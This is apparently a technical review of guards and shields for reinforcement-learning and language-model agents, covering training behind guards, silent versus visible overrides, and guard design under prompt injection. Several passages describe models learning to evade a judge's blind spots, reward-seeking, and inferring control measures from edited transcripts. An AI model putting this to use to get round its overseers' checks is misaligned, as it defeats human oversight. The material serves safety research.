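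On the drone, storing the proposed action with a penalty led to the highest rewards and the fewest overrides with both guards, and the rewards exceeded the unguarded learners' average. Storing the executed action helped with the projecting guard but made results worse with random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because random replacement changes actions more, so the policy was less likely to have chosen the replacement itself.

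The harm was clearest for PPO, an on-policy method, as the derivation predicts. There were also signs of it on the pendulum with the projecting guard. After one version of PPO trained on executed actions, the guard still overrode 28% of its steps on average, compared with 3% after training on proposals, though both figures varied widely. TD3, an off-policy method, had no overrides after training on executed actions.

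Krasowski and colleagues recommend crediting the proposed action, with a penalty, where possible, and crediting the executed action only in off-policy methods. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly say that an on-policy learner must store its own proposed action, while an off-policy learner can treat the filter as an expert and store the filter's action.

Penalties help partly because they counter what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If a guard replaces several unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all earn the same return, which doesn't show the learner which action was closest to being allowed. In the office, if the guard always requests approval for the amount on the invoice, it replaces `pay(florist, 70)` and `pay(florist, 7000)` with the same request. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction makes their returns differ.

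In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, such a penalty clearly improved the on-policy algorithm A2C on a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved it at managing a building's energy use. With the penalty, A2C did slightly worse at navigation, where the best route runs close to obstacles. Large penalties could seriously reduce performance on the pendulum.

They also tested a design that treats the guard as part of the policy and differentiates each correction with respect to the proposed action. They prove that both designs give identical updates for A2C. For TD3, whose policy is deterministic, the simpler design often did better, and the alternative took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. These results favour the simpler design for language models, whose guards are usually ordinary code or other models that don't provide this derivative.

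### Does training behind a guard cost performance?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* warns that a guarded policy is not generally optimal if training ignored the guard. The theorem by Oh and colleagues rules out this loss if the learner trains behind a perfect filter and keeps it afterward. The theorem also covers imperfect training. If a policy's guarded return is within ε of the best possible guarded return, then the policy behind the same filter performs within ε of the best safe policy. The theorem requires that the filter stay the same over time and that every training run start in a state from which the agent can remain safe.

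Oh and colleagues also tested an imperfect filter, a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods, and the learner's final reward was at least as high. In one task, a simulated car had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. A stricter filter, which simulated the consequences of each action, made the car learn faster and earn more reward. Oh and colleagues think this is because the filter prevented crashes while the car explored.

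*FAITH* (2026) uses the same approach for complex control tasks. The policy maximises its return with the filter active, and its reward contains no safety term. But the filter keeps learning during training, so Oh and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a fixed filter, doesn't apply directly.

The theorem also requires that permitted actions never be blocked, and a judge sometimes blocks them. Penalizing the assistant for blocked actions makes this worse. Suppose an email to a supplier is worth 1 and the judge wrongly blocks 40% of such emails. Writing one is then worth 0.6 on average, so the assistant should do it. If each block also carries a penalty of 2, the average falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the assistant learns not to write to suppliers. With a perfect shield, the best safe policy is never penalized, so it remains the best however large the penalty is.

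### Language models: the guard learns, the agent usually doesn't

Few experiments train a language model agent behind a guard. Recent work more often trains the guard. *StepGuard* (2026) trains its guard with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. The first version blocked too many safe calls, so the training gives extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard misclassifies more often. *ToolSafe* (2026) and *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) also train guards by reinforcement learning. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter guard to write feedback that the agent reads before revising its plan.

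For now, advice on training the agent has to rely on the derivation, experiments with simulated robots, and how developers already handle text that the model didn't write.

### Text the model did not write

A language model's action consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and log π(a | h) is the sum of their log-probabilities. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes an algorithm that computes this sum by running the whole transcript through the model once, then applying a mask that limits the loss to tokens the model produced. Without the mask, training would also adjust the model's predictions of tool replies, and unexpected replies would cause sudden jumps in the gradient.

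The masked text still matters as context. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the masked replies in the model's context but excludes them from the loss and from the importance ratio, which compares a token's probability under the new and old weights.

The same mask should also cover the guard's words. This is easy when the override is visible and the note about it arrives as a tool reply. After a silent substitution, software that builds its mask from the layout of the transcript will treat the guard's call as the model's and credit the executed action, even if no developer chose that rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask segment by segment during the run, never afterwards. This prevents the error as long as the guard reports its changes to the training software.

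If the transcript no longer contains the proposal, masking the guard's call leaves the overridden step out of the update, so the gradient is still wrong. The effect is the same as giving the forbidden proposal a return equal to the baseline. In the office example with a baseline of 0.8, the gradients for `pay`, `request_approval` and `halt` would be about 0.07, 0.06 and −0.14, and they would again change with the baseline. To compute the correct gradient, developers need a separate log of each rejected proposal and the transcript that preceded it. They also need this log if the guard silently discards a proposal and prompts the model again.

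Deleting every run that contains an override has the same flaw, though developers may have other reasons to delete some runs. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of the agent model ROME, lists repeated illegal tool calls among the main sources of harmful training data. Training can collapse when the algorithm wrongly assigns high rewards to tokens from such calls.

Even a correct mask may not teach the agent to avoid overrides. *Selective Rollout* gives all of the agent's tokens in a run the same credit. Suppose the assistant proposes an unapproved payment, reads the refusal, obtains approval and then pays. The run succeeds, so the update reinforces the forbidden proposal along with everything else. If the reward depends only on whether the invoice gets paid, runs in which the assistant asks for approval first score no higher, so training does not favor asking first. A small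 penalty for each step or override would make those runs score higher.

### Imitating the guard's corrections

Developers can also train the model to copy the guard by increasing the probability of the guard's action at every overridden step. In the office example, this gives gradients of −0.36 for `pay`, 0.48 for `request_approval` and −0.12 for `halt`. The forbidden payment becomes less likely regardless of the return that followed, and the update uses no baseline.

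But the model then also copies the guard's limitations. The guard may have selected a replacement action only because the rule permits it. If the guard replaces every forbidden call with `halt`, the model learns to give up.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests imitation on simulated agents that have to reach their goals without colliding. Imitation alone can't improve on the filtered controller it copies, because it receives no reward. Giving more weight to reward and less to imitation raised the rate of reaching the goal from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, still without collisions in the training setting. In a more crowded setting, collisions increased.

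### Training with the guard and deploying without it

The same experiments also tested agents with the filter removed after training. Without the imitation term, agents trained with the algorithm SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, in which the filter had replaced different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so the agents never learned to tell those proposals apart. Agents trained with IQL, which relies more closely on actions in the recorded data, collided in 8.0% of episodes. With 16 agents instead of three, both methods led to collisions in every episode. Adding the imitation term eliminated collisions in the training setting and reduced them to between 2% and 13% of episodes with 16 agents.

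An office assistant trained on its guarded return would probably have a similar problem, because the first update in the worked example makes forbidden payments more likely. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover removing the guard or changing it, for example to a new judge that misses different violations.

A developer who wants to remove the guard therefore needs to teach the agent the rule separately, through penalties or corrections, and then test the agent without the guard in a sandbox where forbidden actions do no harm.

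### The rule or the guard's blind spots

A penalty for overrides punishes what the guard catches, which is not always what the rule forbids. Suppose an email with private data is worth 1 to the assistant if it goes out, and the judge catches it with probability q. A caught email earns nothing and costs a penalty c. Its expected value is

(1 − q) − qc = 1 − (1 + c)q.

Suppose a permitted version of the email is worth 0.8. With c = 1, a forbidden email that the judge catches 90% of the time is worth −0.8, so the assistant learns to write the permitted version. But a forbidden wording that the judge catches only 5% of the time is worth 0.9, so training favours it. Raising c to 4 lowers that value to 0.75, below the permitted version's 0.8, which is enough to deter the assistant. No penalty can deter it from a wording that the judge never catches. A higher penalty also increases the benefit of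 making detection less likely, since each percentage point of q lowers the forbidden email's value by (1 + c)/100.

The learner still has to find such a wording. It may do so by chance, but a capable model might also work out what the judge looks for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found related behaviour in OpenAI models. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. Graders, as the paper defines them, include monitors that watch a model after deployment, so a guard would also count.

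To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite preferences of the grader, then compared how the copies behaved. In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader across several coding and alignment tasks.

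This experiment didn't involve overrides, and models with safety training may behave differently. But it suggests that a penalty could teach an agent about the judge without teaching it to care about the rule. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Both then receive the same reward, so training can't separate them. They also warn that training against bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in a particular setting.

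Researchers could adapt this method to guards by teaching one copy of the office assistant that the judge looks for health data, and another that the judge looks only for account numbers. If the second copy starts to mention employees' illnesses in its emails, it has learned to avoid the judge's objections rather than to protect private data.

A correct shield for the payment rules misses no violations, but the judge for the email rule can miss some. The firm could have people or a second judge check a sample of the emails that the first judge let through, and keep the results out of the reward. If violations in that sample increase while overrides decrease, the assistant is learning to break the email rule in ways the first judge misses.

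## How a model reads a substituted action as its own

A silent override can change what the assistant does next even without any training. An agent that sees the correct current state can ignore a false record of its last action, but a language model has to infer the task's state from a transcript that includes its own earlier calls. Those calls are also its main evidence of what it was trying to do.

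A game shows how little a model retains outside the transcript. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and later asked which one they had chosen. The answers spread over all ten, because every run had the same transcript and there was no choice to recall. When the transcript instead named one option as the model's secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Similarly, when a runtime silently replaces `pay` with `request_approval`, the model's input is the same as if it had proposed `request_approval` itself, unless its written reasoning mentions the payment.

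A recorded choice also influences a model more if the model takes it for its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer they can see. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The models then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference.

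### Conditioning and intervening

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how a model can draw false conclusions from its own actions. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew. It correctly learns that, in these records, the opened box always contains the prize.

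Then the model has to choose for itself. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. It now predicts a prize with certainty, as it would after watching the expert open box 1, although the true probability is one half.

The error comes from a hidden common cause. The location of the prize, θ, determined both the expert's choice a and what the expert found. The expert's choice therefore reveals θ, but the model's own choice doesn't, since the model chose without knowing θ. The two situations need different calculations:

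Conditioning: P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) means that something other than the usual process set the action. Once the result o arrives, the model may learn from it in the ordinary way:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

An agent can learn from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it chose the action. Ortega and colleagues call a false inference from the agent's own choice a delusion.

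Over a longer run, a delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who usually picks the best arm. When it conditioned on its own earlier choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of those two runs, it chose the same arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best arm in all three runs.

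No error arises if the model can observe the common cause. If it observes where the prize is, its choice of box gives no further information about θ, and both calculations lead to the same prediction. The error is also small if later observations reveal most of what was hidden. The office's daily limit is a harmless case, because the model can add up the executed payments regardless of who chose them. But the minimum record described earlier, which lists only effects, is sufficient only if the model can observe every relevant fact. Otherwise, the record must also include who chose each action.

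### A request the assistant never made

Suppose the manager has authorised half of the day's invoices, but the transcript doesn't show which ones. The model has learned from the records of clerks who knew. These clerks requested approval for 90% of unauthorised payments and, as a precaution, for 10% of authorised ones. They made the other payments without requesting approval.

The assistant proposes to pay the florist. The guard replaces every first payment to a new supplier with `request_approval`, whether or not the manager has authorised it, and records the request as the assistant's own. If the model reads this request as it would read a clerk's, the probability that the payment is unauthorised becomes

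(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The correct answer is still 0.5, because the guard acted only on the fact that the florist was new. The error also affects the next step, where a model that keeps imitating the clerks would request approval with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 instead of 0.5. A second silent substitution for the same invoice would raise the 0.9 to almost 0.99, although the guard has still supplied no evidence.

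Later evidence can shrink the error without removing it. Suppose a tool reports whether a payment is authorised and is right 95% of the time. If the tool reports that the florist's payment is authorised, the probability that the payment is unauthorised should fall from 0.5 to 0.05. If that probability starts at 0.9, it falls only to 0.32.

Now suppose a different guard checks the manager's incomplete records. It blocks 80% of unauthorised payments and 20% of authorised ones, and the transcript shows the block. This time the override is real evidence, and the probability that the payment is unauthorised is

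(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

To reach this answer, the model needs a rough estimate of the guard's error rate and must ignore its own proposal. Most invoices that clerks paid were authorised, so a model that reads its own `pay` as a clerk's decision starts from a probability of 0.1 that the payment is unauthorised, and the block raises this to only 0.31. The table compares both ways of reading the transcript, and its last three columns give the probability that the payment is unauthorised.

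| Override | What the guard acts on | Correct answer | If the model counts its recorded actions as evidence | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | New supplier | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Silent | Manager's records | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Visible | New supplier | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Visible | Manager's records | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.8 |

A model that ignores its own actions reads the transcript correctly in both cases where overrides are visible. When overrides are silent, both guards produce the same text, so no single reading is correct for both. Overrides therefore need to be visible here, but that isn't enough if the model misreads its own proposals.

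### What training can repair

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with an expert who knows the hidden facts. After each action the model takes, the expert reveals what the right action would have been. They know of no general method that works from stored records alone.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions also removes these delusions. The model's choices in the new data didn't depend on the hidden fact, so they no longer predict it. Developers routinely train an assistant on its own outputs, which may be one reason current models are less prone to such errors than the theory for purely predictive models implies. The paper's experiments used small models and simple games.

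Silent overrides in the training data could undo this repair. If the guard that checks the manager's records turns unauthorised payments into requests, the model learns to treat a recorded request as evidence that a payment was unauthorised. That inference would be correct under this guard, but wrong once the firm installed the guard that acts on new suppliers.

A recorded action is also evidence about what kind of agent is acting. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with diamonds win. A model trained on these players, and asked to play like a winner, therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time. It would play perfectly after a first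 diamond, but when it chooses its first move, it predicts its later moves from those of the random players.

The same mechanism could cause a guard's poor substitutions to make the model's own later actions worse. If the guard silently inserts three pointless `read` calls, the transcript looks like the work of a clumsy assistant, and the model may continue in the same way. This prediction is an extrapolation from a card game, and a model retrained on its own actions should be less susceptible to the effect.

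### Recognising its own text

All of this assumes that the model accepts the guard's action as its own. The original proposal is gone, but the text that led to it remains, so the model can in principle work out what it would probably have done and compare that with the guard's action.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models respond differently to their own writing. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions for the next token,

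H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more options. It was three to four times lower when models were continuing their own text than when they were reading text from elsewhere.

To test whether text from elsewhere is simply harder to predict, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, to between 0.1 and 0.4 units at about 70 billion.

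The effect comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one 32-billion-parameter model, it was absent before post-training. After training on example answers, the effect appeared only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later training stages strengthened it and extended it to text in other positions.

Assistants also seem to choose a topic before they write the first word. A model asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting had usually chosen one already. When the researchers started its answer with a different food, the entropy of the rest of the answer rose. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried. Silently substituting a call to which the model assigned a low probability might similarly make its next steps less predictable, even if it never mentions the call.

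A model uses a different mechanism to report explicitly that somebody else began its answer. G. and Lindsey altered the model's stored representation of the question after the answer was complete, and this changed the model's report. The model apparently compares the question with the answer only when it has to make that report, so it may react to somebody else's text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, whose transcripts alternate between the model's own calls and replies from tools.

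Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied how Claude models judge whether they intended an output. He made a model answer with an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he inserted a representation of the word into the model's internal activity before the answer, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted the word as intended much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Inserting it after the answer had no such effect. The judgment therefore depends partly on what the model was about to do, although Lindsey stresses that such self-knowledge is highly unreliable. An office assistant might naturally propose a request for approval, so the mismatch between a substituted request and what the model was about to do may be small.

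### Whether models notice

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their output. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions such as "Tea or coffee?" and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model had not chosen, as the start of its reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn followed by a user's request for a final answer.

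They recorded whether the model, when asked afterwards, said that some of its text was not its own, and whether its final answer departed from the inserted position. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 in percent.

| Inserted text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged, but position kept | Reverted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Start of answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
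| Complete earlier turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

The model never flagged its own unaltered text. Four of the other seven models flagged almost nothing.

Inserting a complete earlier turn is the closest match to a silent override, and this kind of insertion was also the hardest to notice. In nearly two thirds of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 kept the inserted position and said that the text was its own. When it reverted, about half of its answers gave its usual preference without mentioning the earlier one. In others, it treated the inserted text as its own mistake. After an inserted turn said that waking a child for school was immoral, the model blamed itself for "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

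That example comes from a further test on ethical questions and risky behaviour by AI systems. The model reverted much more often there but hardly ever identified the inserted text as foreign, so strong disagreement with the content evidently doesn't lead it to treat the text as someone else's.

Several other experiments point the same way:

- Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an odd word while 19 open-weight models were writing. All 19 became less certain of what came next, and most answers became incoherent or fixated on the word, but fewer than 0.1% stated that someone had swapped it. Models that commented on the odd word usually blamed a typo, a joke or the user. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say.
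- *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) altered the first half of models' written reasoning. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting this, and sometimes worse.
- Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, let 15 models choose between two answers and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false account in 4% to 33% of cases.

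In Wu's tests, the transcript still contained the model's real choice, an advantage that a silent override removes. When the transcript kept only the choice and not the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. In a similar test on people, 50 participants missed 91% of the swaps.

### Confounds and mixed results for agents

A model can revert without detecting the inserted text. If it strongly prefers tea, it will probably choose tea again whatever the transcript contains. Wang and colleagues therefore also inserted text that agreed with the model's preference. Whether the text agreed with that preference had a large effect on reverting in all eight models, but a much smaller effect on detection. Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked, and the figures in the table come from a cautious version of the question.

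The results for agents are less consistent. Wang and colleagues showed models 500 invented transcripts in which an agent did something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights without permission. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier steps in 88% of cases. But the researchers had no genuine transcripts of the model behaving this badly, so they couldn't tell whether it recognised that it hadn't written the text or refused to admit to misconduct. Most models explicitly criticised the earlier steps in fewer than 10% of cases, though many stopped the misconduct.

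Ordinary transcripts allowed a fairer comparison, because the models had written some of them. With one wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 identified authorship correctly for 80% of programming tasks and 52% of chats, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 was correct for 41% of programming tasks and 74% of chats. Some of these judgements had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label a programming run as their own if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 labelled even most of its own successful runs as not its own.

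A software artefact distorted other results. When the test software reloaded stored runs, it added an encoded tag to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The log viewer didn't display the tag, but the models could read it. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tag as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tag made the model less accurate on some tasks and more accurate on others.

In a more controlled test, 14 models saw the same conversations with some turns replaced. Several could pick out the replaced turns when asked. When they only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replaced turns, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Continuing without being asked is the more realistic condition, since nobody asks an office assistant after each step whether it wrote its own calls.

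None of these experiments replaced a tool call in the middle of a live task. A tool call is short and has a fixed format, so it offers fewer clues than a paragraph of opinion. But the assistant can check the call's effects. For example, a bank statement may show a payment of 40 dollars where the model's reasoning mentions 70. Stronger models have also appeared since these experiments. Self-recognition grows with model size, which suggests that they may notice more, but Cetoli found no clear relation between a model's size and its ability to notice the swap.

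### Believed, undone or recognised

A silent override can therefore have three outcomes. Suppose the guard has replaced `pay(florist, 70)` with `request_approval(florist, 70)` because the florist is a new supplier.

The assistant may treat the record as accurate and conclude that the payment was probably unauthorised. It may then email the florist to say that her invoice is in dispute. No rule forbids this email, so the guard lets it through.

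The assistant may propose `pay` again at the next step, which would undo the override. A correct shield will stop the payment again, so the rule still holds, but the run makes no progress. Other overrides are easier to undo. If the guard silently cuts a payment to 40 dollars to stay within the daily limit, the assistant may pay the remaining 30 the next morning, which is harmless. If a reviewer silently removes a sentence from an email, the assistant may send the sentence separately. The agent in lesong36's bug report behaved like this when it proposed its original email again after a reviewer's edit, though the report doesn't establish why.

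The assistant may instead recognise that the call wasn't its own. This reveals that something can rewrite its transcript, but not what or why. The assistant may report this to the user, distrust the rest of the transcript or conclude that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues warn that a model could use such information to work out how developers are controlling it.

Shielding theory doesn't model any of these reactions. Its safety proof holds anyway because it covers every action the agent could propose next, but its performance results assume that the agent's input correctly describes the state. Ray's larger model, which includes the agent's memory, could represent a falsified transcript as another state, but it couldn't predict which of the three reactions would follow, because that depends on the particular language model. A developer who wants to use silent overrides would have to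 measure the reaction by running the same tasks with silent and visible versions of the same override and comparing what the agent does afterwards.

### When a silent change is harmless

Some silent changes don't mislead anyone. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes software that corrects malformed arguments before a tool receives them. If the assistant writes a payment date in the wrong format and the software fixes it, the payment is still the one the assistant intended, and the record is accurate in every way that matters. *Beyond Prompts* also warns that unrestricted edits can change what a call means. On a retail benchmark in which many actions couldn't be undone, adding such edits gave worse and less reliable results than improving the agent's instructions alone.

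Privacy filters are a harder case. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found that three models included unnecessary private details in 81% to 88% of their tool calls. In one example, a weather query included a full street address and mentioned a cardiology appointment, when the city name would have been enough. Li and Xu's guard rewrites such arguments without changing the model. Across 307 calls, it reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call still served its purpose.

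That measure covers single calls, but an agent may rely on the original wording later. The guard also replaces revealing calendar titles with neutral ones. If the transcript still shows "Chemotherapy Session" and the calendar contains "Appointment", an assistant that later searches for the original title will find nothing. It may conclude that the entry is missing and create another. Adding a line to the transcript with the new title would prevent this without revealing anything to the calendar service.

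### Honesty towards the model

A transcript that attributes the guard's call to the assistant contains a false statement that the assistant relies on. Whether this can wrong a language model is an open question. Cetoli finds "something unseemly" in altering a thought while the model is writing it, though he doesn't assume that the models in his tests experience anything.

The practical objections don't depend on that question. If the manager asks why the assistant requested approval, the assistant can't give the true reason and will probably invent one, as the models in Lindsey's and Cetoli's experiments did. A model that has learned that its transcript may be silently edited also has less reason to trust a true line such as `60 of 100 spent`.

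The best argument for not telling a model that its actions were replaced applies to models that their own developers distrust. Wang and colleagues describe replacing such a model's outputs as a basic tool of AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Telling the model about each replacement would show it what its overseers can detect. Even a neutral note such as `call chosen by guard`, which withholds the reason, reveals that the guard acted. Developers may therefore have good reason to accept a false record for a model they distrust, but that reason doesn't extend to an office assistant that follows a published spending limit.

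### What the logs should contain

People read transcripts too, and a silent override misleads them in the same way. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 unapproved payments in a month, and the guard silently turns each one into a request for approval. The log then shows an assistant that asked for approval 100 times and never broke a rule. A manager who relies on this log might decide that the guard is no longer needed. Conversely, if the guard sends a misleading email, an investigator could blame the model.

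Some guards avoid this problem. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which checks the operating-system calls that a coding agent's tools make, adds a list of denied requests to the tool's output. The agent can then tell why a command failed, and may notice that a tool attempted something malicious. The guard in *Causality Laundering* (2026) returns an error to the agent, stores each denied call in a record of where data came from, and writes its decision and the result of every check to an audit log.

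A developer who has to keep an override silent can still record it accurately in a separate log. For each step, the log would list the proposed call, the executed call, the recorded call and who chose the one that ran. It should also store the exact text that the model received. A log viewer's display isn't a reliable substitute for that text, as the tag that only the models could read shows.

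## How a visible override changes what the agent does next

An accurate log records what an agent did under its guard, but not what it would have done under a different one. An agent that reads that its action was blocked usually responds, and its response affects the rest of the run. The safety proofs for shields hold however the agent responds, but how much useful work it does depends on its response.

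### Why logs of unguarded runs are not enough

A firm choosing a guard might log its agent's actions with no guard running, have several judges score them, and count each judge's errors. Ray proves that this method can't show how well a guard will work if the agent reacts to being blocked.

His proof compares two agents, which could be two versions of the office assistant. Each makes two proposals, and the first breaks the rule in, say, 20% of runs. If the guard allows the first proposal, the second is harmless in both versions. If the guard blocks it, version A's second proposal is still harmless, but version B's breaks the rule half the time. The judge gives every proposal the same score.

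Unguarded runs contain no blocks, so both versions produce the same logs and scores. But if the firm tolerates no violations, the guard has to block every first proposal, although 80% are harmless. It can then allow version A's second proposal but has to block version B's, even though half of those are harmless. The guard therefore wrongly blocks an average of 0.8 proposals per run with version A and 1.3 with version B. In general, these averages are 1 − q and (1 − q) + (1 − p), where q is the probability that the first proposal breaks the rule and p is the probability that version B's second proposal breaks it after a block.

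Collecting more logs doesn't help, because the difference between the two versions never appears in them. A firm can still use logs to bound the risk, as Baheri and Wei do by assuming that the assistant responds to every block in the most harmful way permitted. But the firm has to run the assistant with the guard on to find out how much work it will complete.

A guard that ends the run at its first block is an exception. Until that block, the run is the same as an unguarded one, provided the agent doesn't know about the guard in advance. Afterwards there is no behaviour to predict. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard, which sets its thresholds using logs of safe runs. The drawback is that the agent cannot recover after a block.

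### A rule for blocking that looks ahead

Ray's "controlled episode" model includes what the logs leave out. Its state covers the environment, the agent's memory and whether a violation has already happened. At each step, the guard allows or blocks the proposal based on the complete history, and its decision can change the probabilities of everything that follows. The aim is to block as few harmless proposals as possible while keeping the risk of a violation during the run below a limit.

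Let p be the probability, given the history, that the current proposal breaks the rule. Let w be the cost of blocking a harmless proposal and λ the cost of letting a violation through. V_block and V_allow are the expected costs of the rest of the run after each decision, assuming that the guard decides as well as possible from then on. The total expected costs are

Blocking: w(1 − p) + V_block

Allowing: λp + V_allow

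The guard should block if blocking costs no more than allowing, which means

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ, where Γ = V_block − V_allow.

The left side concerns only the current proposal. Γ measures how much worse a block makes the rest of the run. If the agent tends to respond to a block with another violation, Γ is large, and the guard needs stronger evidence of a violation before blocking is worthwhile. If a block makes the rest of the run go better, Γ is negative, and even weak evidence can justify blocking. The risk limit determines λ, since a stricter limit increases the penalty for each violation.

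Ray illustrates the rule with a run of at most two proposals. The judge gives the first proposal a high score in 40% of runs and a low score in the rest. The first proposal breaks the rule with probability 0.8 if it scores high and 0.2 if it scores low. If the guard allows it, the run ends. If the guard blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores low but breaks the rule with probability 0.6 if the first scored high and only 0.02 if the first scored low.

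The guard may let a violation through in at most 5% of runs, and each wrongly blocked proposal carries a penalty of 1. The best guard with full memory blocks both proposals when the first scores high. When the first scores low, the guard allows the first about 35% of the time and otherwise blocks it and allows the second. This guard wrongly blocks an average of 0.551 proposals per run.

A guard that uses only the current score and the step number can't distinguish the dangerous second proposals from the harmless ones, and its cost rises to 0.863. A guard with one fixed threshold also has to treat low-scoring first and second proposals alike, which raises its cost to 1.137. All three guards use the same judge and meet the same risk limit. The fixed-threshold guard has twice the cost of the guard with full memory because it ignores how the agent reached its current proposal.

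The formula also explains why the best guard sometimes allows a low-scoring first proposal. With a 5% limit, λ is about 4.44, so the left side is 4.44 × 0.2 − 0.8 ≈ 0.09. After a block, the guard would allow the second proposal, which has an expected penalty of 4.44 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09. Γ is therefore also about 0.09, so blocking and allowing are equally good, whereas a guard that ignored Γ would block every time.

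Applying this rule requires a finite model with known probabilities. For a language model agent, Γ depends on how a particular language model responds to a particular message, which nobody knows before trying it. Baheri and Wei's risk bound still holds when the language model changes, but an estimate of Γ may not.

### The same tasks with and without a guard

Ray compared two guards, each using a judge model placed in front of a working agent. The stricter guard used the small judge mentioned earlier, which has 3 billion parameters, with a threshold of 0.5. The lighter one used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, worked on banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while attackers hid instructions in the tools' replies. Each row of the table covers 949 runs.

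| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The lighter guard cost the agent few completed tasks, but its reduction in attacks from 45 to 30 could be chance.

Totals like these can hide changes in both directions. Ray therefore repeated the 389 runs from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, and compared the results pair by pair. The stricter guard prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The lighter guard prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it, so 51 outcomes changed for a net reduction of seven successful attacks.

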